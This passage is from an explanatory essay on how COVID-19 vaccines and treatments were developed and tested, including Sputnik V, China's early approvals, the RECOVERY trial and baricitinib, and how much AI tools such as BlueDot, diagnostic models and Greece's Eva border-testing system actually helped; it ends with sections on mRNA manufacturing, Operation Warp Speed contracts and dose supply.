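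A month would still have saved many lives. Retrospective modeling suggests that vaccines arriving 30 days earlier would have prevented about 53,000 deaths in the United States and 10,000 in Britain by July 2021, rising to 130,000 and 48,000 if they had arrived 90 days earlier. These figures depend heavily on the cutoff date, because people vaccinated earlier also lose their protection earlier. If the count runs to the end of 2021, the American figure for 90 days falls by half.

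More intelligence would not have helped much in 2020. The idea of challenge trials was public by the end of March, and most of the eight months would have gone to growing the virus, testing it and watching infected people. The useful advice, given years earlier, would have been to keep isolation units and a manufacturer ready and to agree with regulators on how much weight to give a challenge result.

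### The British study

Britain did run a challenge study. On 20 October 2020 the government put £33.6 million into a program with Imperial College London, the company hVIVO and the Royal Free Hospital (UK government, *Expert partnership to explore and establish Human Challenge studies of COVID-19*). It was due to start in January and have results by May 2021 (University of Southampton, *Expert partnership to explore and establish Human Challenge studies of Covid-19*, 2020). The ethics committee approved the study in February, the same week Britain reached its target of offering 15 million people a first vaccine dose, according to Royal Free London. Volunteers entered the study between 6 March and 8 July, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. The work therefore took more than eight months from the announcement, much as Nguyen and colleagues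 had predicted, although there was little reason to hurry with vaccines already in use.

In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, Killingley and colleagues (2022) describe a study that aimed to find a dose of the virus that would safely infect more than half of the participants. It did not test a vaccine. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 29 had the virus dripped into their noses, but two turned out to have antibodies already. Of the other 34, 18 became infected, 16 of them with mild or moderate symptoms, and there were no serious adverse events. O'Hare (2022) explains in *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection* that the dose was roughly what a single droplet of nasal fluid contains when a person is most infectious.

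Researchers could time each infection from exposure, which is hard to do with ordinary patients because they seldom know when they caught the virus. Infected volunteers had detectable virus and early symptoms after about 42 hours on average, much sooner than the five to six days estimated earlier. The virus peaked at around day five, and the nose still contained live virus for about ten days on average. People without symptoms could carry as much virus as people with them. Rapid home tests tracked infectious virus well, though they missed some at the start and end of an infection. Testing twice a week would have caught an infection before the person had produced 70 to 80% of their live virus. These findings may be the best argument for having started sooner, because they would have been more useful in the summer of 2020, when governments were deciding how long people should isolate and whether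 cheap tests were good enough, than a year later.

Most of the infected volunteers lost some of their sense of smell, and three had not fully recovered it after 90 days. The infected volunteers also did slightly worse than the others on memory and planning tests over the following year, though none reported noticing a problem.

Challenge trials for COVID-19 have since become harder to run, because almost everyone has some immunity. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to infect people who already had antibodies. Most did not develop a lasting infection, even at much higher doses. Regulators have become slightly more open to using challenge data. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 discussion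 in which regulators from Europe and Australia said challenge data could support an application for a dengue vaccine but could not yet replace large field trials.

### Russia registers Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered a COVID-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, before any other country had approved one for general use. The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, had made it from two harmless cold viruses, one for each dose, that carry the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein. The institute had tested the vaccine on 76 people. Its phase 3 trial had not started, and Moderna's had been running for two weeks.

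The registration was narrower than the announcement suggested. Until January 2021 the vaccine was meant mainly for people at high risk, such as doctors and teachers. On 2 December the health minister, Mikhail Murashko, told the United Nations that more than 100,000 people had been vaccinated, which was about 0.07% of the population. Russia had registered its vaccine four months before Britain, which waited for the results of Pfizer's trial, authorized one. But Moscow opened its mass vaccination centers on 5 December, only three days before Britain gave its first injection.

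The main reason was that Russia had hardly any vaccine. It had hoped to make 30 million doses in 2020 but cut the target to about two million because manufacturers struggled to produce the vaccine, especially the second dose, in large vessels.

The vaccine turned out to work well. In February 2021, Denis Logunov and colleagues reported in The Lancet that 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people fell ill, against 62 of 4,902 on placebo, an efficacy of 91.6%. Some outside scientists found inconsistencies in the figures and asked for the raw data, which the institute did not release. Data from other countries that used the vaccine also suggest it was effective. But Russia could not have known this in August. CureVac's vaccine had also produced antibodies in early trials, and it later fell short on efficacy.

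Registering the vaccine early also made it harder to test. In December, Gamaleya stopped recruiting at about 31,000 of a planned 40,000 people because it was hard to justify giving anyone a placebo when the vaccine was available outside the trial.

Many Russians did not want Sputnik V. In surveys by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, the share unwilling to take it rose from 58% in December 2020 to 62% in February 2021, after The Lancet had published good trial results. Respondents most often gave side effects as their reason. The rushed registration probably did some harm, but many Russians already distrusted official medicine. By the end of June 2021, about 16% of Russians had received a first dose of any vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans.

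### China's emergency use

China began vaccinating selected groups under an emergency-use rule on 22 July 2020, a month before it told the public. It had already allowed the armed forces to use CanSino's vaccine in June. The civilian program used killed-virus vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac, and covered people such as health workers, border staff and employees of state companies going abroad. By the end of November, it had given more than 1.5 million doses, according to Zeng Yixin of the National Health Commission. That was far more than Russia had given, but in a country of 1.4 billion it was about one dose for every 930 people.

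Sinopharm and Sinovac could not test their vaccines in China because it had too few infections, so they ran trials in countries such as Brazil, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Sinopharm's two vaccines had efficacies of 78% and 73%. Sinovac's vaccine had an efficacy of 51% among Brazilian health workers and 84% in Turkey. In Chile, where millions of people received it, Sinovac's vaccine reduced symptomatic disease by about 66% and deaths by 86%, so a challenge trial that counted mild infections would have understated its benefit.

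Early use of these vaccines did little visible harm, but the lack of evidence caused trouble later. The trials had included few older people, so China at first gave the vaccines mainly to adults under 60. In March 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading, only about half of people over 80 had received two doses. China's success in keeping the virus out was probably just as important a cause of this low rate, because for two years people that age in most Chinese cities had little reason to fear the virus.

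### What the comparison can show

Neither Russia nor China gave large numbers of people early protection by authorizing vaccines before efficacy results. This doesn't mean that the regulatory step never matters. Both governments authorized the vaccines early only for limited groups, so neither program showed what would have happened if everyone had been allowed a vaccine in August 2020. Russia was short of doses, which would have held back any campaign. China had so little virus that even a perfect vaccine would have prevented few deaths there that year. Most of the figures on early vaccination come from officials who had reasons to make the programs look good.

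The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, authorized Sinopharm's vaccine for frontline workers in September 2020, registered it for general use in December, and by spring 2021 had one of the fastest vaccination campaigns in the world. The comparison is limited because the country has only about ten million people, it could import its doses, and its trial was already producing results when the general campaign began.

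When the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine in late 2020, the United States already had millions of doses in storage, so authorizing it a few weeks earlier would have put doses into nursing homes in the middle of a wave. Russia, by contrast, authorized its vaccine in August, months before its factories were ready to supply it.

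## AI tools in 2020 and 2021, and the trials that tested treatments

In 2020, some people hoped computers would make most of the waiting unnecessary. In May, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that AI would test trillions of possible drugs and vaccines on tens of thousands of simulated patients in hours or days (Kurzweil (2020), in *AI-powered bio-tech can help deploy a vaccine in record time*). He thought this method could already speed up development of a COVID-19 vaccine and would remove the need for human trials by the end of the decade.

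His own examples were more modest. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia had used simulators to choose an immune-boosting ingredient for a flu vaccine, which other researchers were then testing in people. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had used supercomputers to narrow a billion molecules down to about 30 worth testing in a laboratory.

No simulation replaced any part of the 2020 vaccine trials. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *What AI Can–and Can’t–Do in the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine* that "our predictive models aren't good enough to give you reliable data." The same article describes a Stanford team whose software ranked parts of the virus by how likely they were to provoke an immune response. Many of its top choices were on the spike, which vaccine designers had already picked. Inovio's software designed a vaccine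 in three hours, compared with two days for Moderna, but Inovio took 83 days to get its vaccine into people and Moderna took 65. Kurzweil's deadline for the end of human trials is still about three years away, so that part of his forecast could still come true.

Narrow AI did have other uses in the pandemic, and a few of them worked.

### Outbreak alerts

BlueDot, a company in Toronto, uses software to scan news reports and official notices in dozens of languages, and its analysts check what the software finds. On 31 December 2019 it warned its clients about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO's office in China noticed the Wuhan health commission's announcement the same day. The common claim that BlueDot beat the WHO by more than a week is based on comparing BlueDot's private alert with a public statement.

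Another automated system, HealthMap at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert on 30 December. The Associated Press reported that HealthMap rated the outbreak only three out of five for seriousness. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist who edits the ProMED mailing list, had started writing her own warning about four hours earlier, after a contact emailed her. She sent it half an hour after HealthMap's alert, with much more detail. The software's lead of perhaps half an hour was small compared with the weeks officials took to act.

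BlueDot's forecast of where the virus would spread was more useful. Its researchers used airline ticket data to rank the cities that received the most travelers from Wuhan, and Bangkok came first. The first case outside China was confirmed there on 13 January, the day before they published the ranking. This was good work, though Bancel reached much the same conclusion by looking up flights.

### Scans and risk scores

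In hospitals, researchers hoped that AI could diagnose COVID-19 from a chest scan or predict which patients would get worse. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed every such model they could find and updated the review as more appeared. At least two reviewers extracted the data from each study and used a standard checklist to judge how likely its results were to mislead. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66 models in 51 studies. Forty-seven were for diagnosis, 34 of them based on medical images. Another 16 predicted what would happen to patients, and three predicted who in the general population was at risk of being hospitalized. Wynants and colleagues rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none of them.

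Many of the models had excellent reported scores. The usual measure is the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. A perfect model has a C index of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One scan-reading model scored 0.996, but its developers had tested it on COVID-19 patients from China and healthy controls from the United States. A program that could only tell Chinese scanners from American ones could have done just as well. Another team built a model of severe illness using data from 105 children, only eight of whom were severely ill, and reported a perfect score on the same children.

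Other mistakes were harder to see. Some teams left out patients who were still in the hospital when the study ended, which removed many of the long, difficult cases and distorted the predicted risks. Few teams checked whether, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of getting worse did get worse.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Michael Roberts and colleagues, 2021), a larger review of AI for chest images, found the same thing. It started with 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020. After screening, 415 remained, and only 62 of those described their methods well enough to review in detail. None of the 62 was fit for use with patients. Some teams had taken their healthy or pneumonia scans from a collection of children aged one to five, so their models may have learned to recognize children.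 Others had downloaded merged datasets without realizing that the same images appeared twice, and so tested their models on images used to train them. Derek Driggs, one of the reviewers, told MIT Technology Review about a model trained on scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. The sickest patients were usually lying down, so the model learned to predict severe illness from posture.

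Even a sound model would have been of limited use for diagnosis. One of the better ones in Wynants and colleagues' first reviews detected 90% of cases and cleared 96% of people without the disease. Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients have COVID-19. The model finds 45 of the 50 cases but also flags 38 people without it, so nearly half of its positive results are wrong. PCR tests do better, and they were the real shortage in early 2020. By the final update of their review, in 2022, Wynants and colleagues had stopped assessing diagnostic models because tests had become easy to get.

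That final update covered 606 developments or checks of models that predict risk, and rated 29 at low risk of bias. One model it singled out, from Britain, predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It came from the ISARIC research network, which had written its data collection plan years before the pandemic and activated it in January 2020. The network's best-known tool scores the risk of death from eight ordinary facts, such as age, breathing rate and oxygen level. A doctor can add up the score by hand. Its designers had data on more than 35,000 patients from 260 hospitals. A machine-learning model built on the same patients' data did only slightly better.

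So data was the limiting factor here, and getting data depended on organization. Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19*, had also complained of small, unbalanced datasets, and noted that most imaging papers had no plan for how a hospital would use the result. More careful thinking would also have helped, since statisticians had warned against nearly all of these errors for years. An AI reviewer of today's quality would probably catch most of them in minutes, but it could not have supplied the missing scans.

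### Testing travelers in Greece

The clearest success for AI in 2020 was at the Greek border. Greece reopened to tourists that summer but could test only about one in six of the households that arrived each day. From August to November, a system called Eva chose which households to test. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021), by Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system.

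Travelers filled in a form at least a day before they arrived, giving their country, region, age and sex. Eva grouped them into types and estimated from recent test results how common infection was in each type. It assigned most tests to the types with the highest estimates. Testing only those types would have missed outbreaks starting elsewhere, so Eva also assigned some tests to types with little data. Statisticians call this trade-off a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. Results came back within about two days and went into the next round of estimates.

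Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the peak of the season. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published case figures, the kind most of Europe used. The published figures were a poor guide, partly because they lagged behind actual infections.

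These numbers come from reweighting Eva's own test results, since Greece never ran a random system alongside it. The method is standard and the gain is large, so the conclusion is probably right. It is harder to say how much illness Eva prevented, because nobody knows how many people each infected tourist would have infected.

Unlike the scan-reading models, Eva collected new data every day on exactly the people it had to make decisions about, and the Greek government had agreed in advance to act on those decisions. Other countries could have used Eva's clever mathematics, but most didn't.

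### Baricitinib

AI also suggested a drug that worked. BenevolentAI, a London company, keeps a knowledge graph, a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases that its software extracts from scientific papers. In late January 2020 its researchers searched the graph for an approved drug that might stop the new virus from entering lung cells. They focused on AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material, including viruses. The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the enzyme strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. The researchers picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill made by Eli Lilly, because an ordinary dose should be enough to block the enzyme.

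Peter Richardson and colleagues published the idea on 4 February in a Lancet letter, *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*. They proposed that the drug might reduce inflammation as well as keep the virus out of cells. Its effect on inflammation, which doctors already knew from treating arthritis, is probably the main reason it helps.

The first large trial, run by the NIH, gave baricitinib to its first patient on 8 May, 94 days after the letter. It compared baricitinib plus the antiviral drug remdesivir with remdesivir alone in 1,033 hospital patients. The median time to recovery was seven days with baricitinib and eight without. The 28-day mortality was 5.1% with baricitinib and 7.8% without, but the difference could have been due to chance. The FDA authorized the combination on 19 November 2020, 289 days after the letter.

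Lilly's own trial, with 1,525 patients, missed its main target of reducing the share of patients who got worse. It did find a drop in deaths, from 13% to 8%, and in July 2021 the FDA allowed doctors to use baricitinib without remdesivir. The strongest evidence came from Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested the drug in 8,156 patients. Deaths fell from 13.6% to 12.4%, even though about 95% of the patients were already taking a steroid. The FDA gave baricitinib full approval for hospitalized adults in May 2022.

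BenevolentAI's search took days, but confirming that baricitinib reduced deaths took two years. Part of that delay was avoidable. RECOVERY did not start testing baricitinib until 2 February 2021, almost exactly a year after the letter. Many other treatments were competing for the trial's patients, and nobody could tell in advance that this one should go first. Luccioni and colleagues, who had surveyed more than 300 papers on AI and COVID-19, found that few of the AI drug proposals had reached formal testing by July 2020. Many of the teams had no laboratory or company to make and test the compounds.

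### How RECOVERY worked

RECOVERY was a platform trial, which tests several treatments against a shared control group and adds or drops treatments as results arrive. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford wrote the first plan around 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined on 19 March.

They made it easy to take part. A doctor or nurse explained the trial, took consent, and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the treatments. There was no placebo, and staff filled in a single short form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. National health records supplied the rest. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which can be recorded without interpretation. The country's chief medical officers wrote to hospitals asking them to enroll patients in this trial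 and a couple of others, and to avoid giving unproven drugs outside trials. Within three months, about 175 hospitals had enrolled more than 11,000 people.

Testing several drugs against one shared control group takes fewer patients than running a separate trial for each. Suppose researchers want to test four drugs on 2,000 patients each. Four separate trials, each with 2,000 controls, would need 16,000 patients in total. One trial with a shared group of 4,000 controls would need 12,000 and would give a more precise comparison for each drug.

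Dexamethasone was in the trial from the start. It is a cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system, and doctors have used it since around 1960. In early 2020 experts had reasonable grounds to disagree about whether to give it to COVID-19 patients. Severe cases seemed to involve an immune response that damaged the lungs, which was a reason to use it. But steroids can slow the body's clearance of a virus, and the WHO advised against using them routinely.

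RECOVERY gave 2,104 patients 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days, and compared them with 4,321 patients on usual care.

| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone saved about one in eight of the patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who did not need oxygen and may have harmed them, which helps explain why doctors' impressions had been so mixed. Horby and Landray announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined RECOVERY, and British hospitals adopted the drug the same day. Baricitinib had taken longer than those 89 days to get from a published suggestion to its first patient in a large trial.

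The trial was just as useful for ruling out treatments. The FDA had authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for emergency use on 28 March, and President Trump had promoted it. RECOVERY's results, released in early June, showed no benefit. Of the patients given the drug, 25.7% died, compared with 23.5% of those on usual care. The FDA withdrew its authorization on 15 June.

### Why most other trials answered nothing

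Dexamethasone lowered the overall death rate by 2.8 percentage points, an effect that only a large trial can detect. With 100 patients in each group and about a quarter of them dying, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about six points, enough to hide a 2.8-point effect. With as many patients as RECOVERY had, chance shifts the difference by about 1.1 points.

*Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), by the FDA officials Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, found that only about 5% of the arms in registered trials of COVID-19 treatments, meaning the groups assigned to a particular treatment, were both randomized and large enough to give a usable answer. In July 2020, the news site STAT found that about 39% of trials had enrolled or planned to enroll fewer than 100 patients, and that one trial in six was testing hydroxychloroquine or a closely related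 drug.

The United States had excellent researchers and more patients than Britain, but no one who could get its hospitals to work on the same trial. American hospitals are separate businesses or universities, with their own ethics boards, lawyers and record systems, so the organizers of a large trial have to negotiate with each of them. Researchers get more credit for leading a small trial than for enrolling patients in someone else's. Busy community hospitals, where most patients were, often had no research staff. The NIH ran good trials, including the first of baricitinib, but they reached only a small part of the country.

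Doctors hoped that convalescent plasma, which contains antibodies from people who have recovered, would help the sick. An American program led by the Mayo Clinic gave it to more than 90,000 patients by the end of August 2020, but without a randomized control group, its data could not settle whether plasma worked. The RECOVERY trial randomized 11,558 patients, and 24% died in both the group given plasma and the group not given it. If the American program had chosen at random who got plasma first, it could have had the answer within a couple of months, probably by June.

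None of this seems to show a lack of intelligence. The statisticians involved knew that small trials were a waste, and RECOVERY's plan was public. A general AI could have drafted the contracts and ethics applications much faster, which might have removed much of the excuse. But it could not have made several thousand hospitals agree on one trial, which takes a funder or government willing to insist.

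### Which saved more lives

In March 2021 the National Health Service in England estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. The global figure is rough because it depends on how many patients in poorer countries got the drug and how many doctors would have used steroids anyway. Fewer than one in ten patients in RECOVERY's usual-care group received dexamethasone, so the trial probably changed what most British doctors did.

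There is no comparable estimate for baricitinib, but RECOVERY's figures imply that it saved one life for about every 80 patients treated, so treating a million patients would have saved about 12,000 lives. Baricitinib costs far more than dexamethasone, and it came into wide use later, when vaccines had made severe illness rarer. Even on generous assumptions about baricitinib, the trial system saved far more lives, probably by a factor of ten or more.

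The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since a trial can save lives only if somebody proposes a drug that works. By March 2022 RECOVERY had identified four treatments that reduced deaths, at least in some patients. One was baricitinib, a respectable result for a few days' work by one company. But good ideas were easier to replace than good trials. Doctors had proposed two of the other three, dexamethasone and the arthritis drug tocilizumab, without AI, and some would probably have tried baricitinib or a similar drug in time. Without large trials, baricitinib would have looked no more promising than hydroxychloroquine, which had attracted far more enthusiasm.

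### The Cambridge vaccine

The University of Cambridge's coronavirus vaccine, which Gavi described in June 2026 as designed entirely by AI, is the best recent test of how much time AI design saves. Its first human results were new then, but researchers had designed it in June 2020 and first injected it into a person in December 2021.

In *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*, Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues (2023) aimed to make one vaccine against all the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes SARS, SARS-CoV-2 and many bat viruses. They downloaded the known spike sequences and used software to build a family tree. From the tree they computed an artificial version of the spike's receptor-binding domain, the part that attaches to human cells, that was as close as possible to every virus in the group. They then altered patches of it to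 match sites where known antibodies attach to both SARS and SARS-CoV-2. Finally, they added a sugar attachment point so that the sugar would cover a site that differs a lot between the viruses and steer the immune system toward the shared sites. They tested the designs in mice and chose the one that ranked first or second against each of the four viruses tested.

Cambridge Enterprise's *A new era of universal vaccine design* credits machine learning, but Vishwanath and colleagues describe using established programs to build family trees and model proteins. People decided what to change, and tests in mice determined which design was chosen. The vaccine can fairly be called "designed by computer", though calling it "designed entirely by AI" is a stretch.

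The dates after the design come mostly from the trial registry (ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine* (2021)).

| Stage | Dates | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | June 2020 | 1 at most |
| Animal tests, manufacture and approvals | July 2020 to 14 December 2021 | 17.5 |
| Enrolling 39 volunteers | 14 December 2021 to 1 September 2023 | 20.5 |
| Remaining follow-up | to 1 September 2024 | 12 |
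| Analysis and publication | to 18 May 2026 | 20.5 |

Design took 0.6% of Moderna's 342 days and at most about 1.4% of Cambridge's six years. At the end of those periods, Moderna had an authorized vaccine, while Cambridge had the results of a phase 1 trial.

Little of the delay was biological. In 2020, the University of Cambridge announced in *Cambridge-developed SARS-CoV-2 vaccine receives £1.9million from UK government for clinical trial* that the trial could start that autumn or early the next year. It began about a year late and then enrolled fewer than two people a month, whereas Moderna had enrolled 45 in four weeks. At first the trial accepted only people who had received two vaccine doses and never caught the virus, and the Omicron variant was about to make such people scarce. An older version of the ISRCTN entry shows that the organizers later loosened the rules, added a second site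 and moved the end of recruitment from May 2022 to September 2023. Funding also mattered. The government award and the company's own contribution came to £2.3 million, while IEEE Spectrum put the American government's support for Moderna at $2.48 billion by the autumn of 2020, though that also paid for huge trials and millions of doses.

The delay also made the trial's results harder to interpret. The trial gave volunteers two doses, 28 days apart, at one of four strengths, and measured side effects and antibodies, but not whether the vaccine protected anyone. By the time the volunteers joined, their histories of vaccination and infection varied widely, so it was hard to tell what the new vaccine had added (Foster, in *Preventing the next pandemic using AI-designed vaccines*). In 2020 almost nobody had any immunity, so the same trial would have shown the vaccine's effect much more clearly.

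The vaccine appears safe so far. *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports no serious side effects and 23 milder problems that might have come from the vaccine. The antibody results were weak, and higher doses did not clearly produce more antibodies. The second-highest dose raised virus-blocking activity against one Omicron variant and the highest dose raised it against Delta, but neither raised it against SARS, the main test of whether the vaccine is broader than existing ones. Blood from six volunteers contained antibodies to the shared sites the designers had targeted. That is encouraging, but it is far from enough to support scientific lead Jonathan Heeney's statement that the team's vaccines "will continue to provide protection" as viruses mutate.

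Computer design has helped other vaccines get further. In June 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, which displays an ordinary piece of the spike on a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington designed by computer. The vaccine had an established manufacturer, SK bioscience, and funding from CEPI.

The Cambridge team plans a phase 2 trial with more than 200 people, according to Q Radio's *New AI-designed vaccine could prevent pandemics and save millions of lives*. But DIOSynVax's next priority is a flu vaccine that would last several seasons. The company has finished the early animal work, and Heeney said in August 2026 that manufacturing could begin in 2027 if it gets the funding (Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026)).

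## Manufacturing the doses and getting people vaccinated

Authorization allowed Pfizer and Moderna to ship their vaccines, but until about April 2021 the United States did not have enough doses for everyone who wanted one. Most poorer countries waited much longer for enough doses. By that summer the United States had plenty of vaccine, but tens of millions of adults would not take it.

### Making an mRNA vaccine in bulk

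A billion doses of Moderna's mRNA vaccine, at 100 micrograms each, contain only 100 kilograms of mRNA, and a billion doses of Pfizer's, at 30 micrograms each, contain 30 kilograms. The hard part is making the mRNA pure enough, enclosing it in fat and filling the vials.

The steps are much the same as for the doses that Corbett and colleagues gave to mice, but on a far larger scale. Workers grow tanks of bacteria that carry small rings of DNA encoding the spike, then break the bacteria open and cut the rings into straight strands. Enzymes copy these strands into mRNA within hours. Workers then pump the mRNA in water against a stream of lipids dissolved in alcohol, and the fat particles form almost instantly where the streams meet. Pfizer divided this work among plants in Missouri, Massachusetts and Michigan. Więcek writes in Asterisk that the company reportedly cut the time to make a batch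 from 110 days to 60 during 2020 and 2021.

Lipids were scarce early on. Before the pandemic, regulators had approved only one drug that used lipid particles like those in the mRNA vaccines, a treatment for a rare nerve disease, so only a few specialist companies made the charged lipid, and in small amounts. Each dose of Moderna's vaccine contains about 1.9 milligrams of lipid, so a billion doses require nearly two tonnes. Late in 2020, Pfizer halved its production target for the year from 100 million doses to 50 million and blamed the slow start of its raw material suppliers. Mixing was also hard to scale up because bigger mixers produce different particles, so Pfizer ran many small ones side by side.

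Vaccine makers also competed for filters, disposable tank liners and glass vials. By December 2020, GAO reports, federal officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. By March 2021, most of the companies said that supplies no longer held them back. But GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a later audit of the vaccine program, found that the priority orders had begun to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and of the seasonal flu vaccine. Accidents also caused some shortages, as when a fire at an American plant and an explosion at a foreign one disrupted the supply of the same raw material.

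Filling vials was slow too. In early 2021 Moderna asked the FDA to let it put up to 15 doses in a vial that had held ten, and the FDA agreed on 1 April. Pharmacists had found an even easier gain in December 2020, when they noticed that Pfizer's five-dose vials usually held enough for six if the syringe wasted little. Counting the sixth dose raised the supply from those vials by a fifth.

Trained staff were harder to find. One plant told GAO that it struggled to hire managers to oversee safety and quality. The State Department sped up visas for foreign engineers who could install equipment, and the Department of Defense agreed to lend two plants 16 people to work in quality control. Some countries had no production capacity to expand. Alexandra Jones, a senior British official, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Britain could not make mRNA vaccines at all before the pandemic.

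Planning software or one good analyst could have predicted many of these shortages in the spring of 2020 by multiplying the ingredients of one dose by a few billion. Acting on the forecast was harder, because someone other than the suppliers had to pay for the new plants. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues point out in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) that demand for lipids and vials might last only a year or two, and that suppliers can't raise prices enough in a pandemic to pay for plants that will later stand idle.

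### Operation Warp Speed's contracts

Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, began in May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defense departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. It ordered 100 million doses from each of six companies before anyone knew whose vaccine would work.

| Company | Order in 2020 | Price of 100 million doses | When the government paid |
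| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer | July | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization |
| Moderna | August | $1.2 billion | At milestones, before authorization |
| Janssen | August | $1.0 billion | At milestones, before authorization |
| AstraZeneca | October | $1.2 billion | At milestones, before authorization |
| Novavax | July | $1.6 billion | At milestones, before authorization |
| Sanofi | July | $1.8 billion | At milestones, before authorization |

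Including separate payments for research and trials, awards up to November 2020 totaled $12.8 billion. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion, partly by using options to buy more from Pfizer and Moderna. The FDA never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's vaccine, and it authorized Novavax's only in July 2022. So more than half the value of the orders in the table was for vaccines that protected almost no Americans when they were most needed. This was a small cost of not knowing in July 2020 which vaccines would work.

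Pfizer took the risk of failure itself, and the government took most of it for the other companies. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, explain why the government usually does better by taking the risk. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a one in five chance of success. A company that gets paid only if it succeeds needs at least $5 billion to break even. A company with a four in five chance needs only $1.25 billion, but a government that can't tell the two apart has to offer each $5 billion. If the government instead reimburses the companies for their factories, it pays each $1 billion. Ahuja and colleagues recommend paying slightly less than the full cost, so that companies with hopeless candidates don't apply, and adding a reward for speed. Moderna's contract included such a reward, an extra $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by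 31 January 2021.

Advance funding also gave federal officials more information about production. The other five companies let officials into their plants, while Pfizer did not, and officials told GAO that they knew less about Pfizer's production as a result.

### The contamination at Emergent

The program's worst manufacturing failure happened, despite government funding and inspections, at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. The government had supported the plant since 2012 as reserve capacity for a pandemic, and in June 2020 it committed $628 million, mostly to reserve space there. That same month, a Warp Speed official warned that the plant had too few trained staff and needed close monitoring.

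The AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines both use a harmless virus as a carrier. In early 2021 AstraZeneca's carrier virus got into a batch of Janssen's vaccine. Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company, caught the mistake in its own checks, and Emergent had to discard enough material for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors then found that workers had moved between the two production areas without records showing that they had showered and changed. Production stopped for more than three months. House investigators later concluded that poor quality control at Emergent had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

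The Defense Department's quality control staff were due to leave Emergent in mid-February 2021 but stayed until mid-April because the company was still hiring. So the government knew the plant was understaffed before and during the failure. Software that checked production records every day might have caught the contamination sooner, but the main mistake was to put two similar viruses in one understaffed building. Officials probably did that because few other plants could grow such viruses in bulk. The lost doses mattered more to countries still waiting for vaccines than to Americans, who hardly noticed because Pfizer and Moderna had enough for them by May.

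### How many doses there were, month by month

In its running totals, the CDC counts a dose as distributed once it reaches a state or another delivery site. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, according to GAO, which is more than the CDC counted as distributed. Reports of injections could take four or five days to reach the CDC, so the true share of doses used was a little higher than the table shows.

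| End of | Doses distributed so far | Injections reported so far | Share used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | 12 million | 3 million | 23% |
| January 2021 | 50 million | 31 million | 62% |
| February | 96 million | 75 million | 78% |
| March | 196 million | 150 million | 77% |
| April | about 310 million | 240 million | 77% |
| May | about 367 million | 296 million | 81% |

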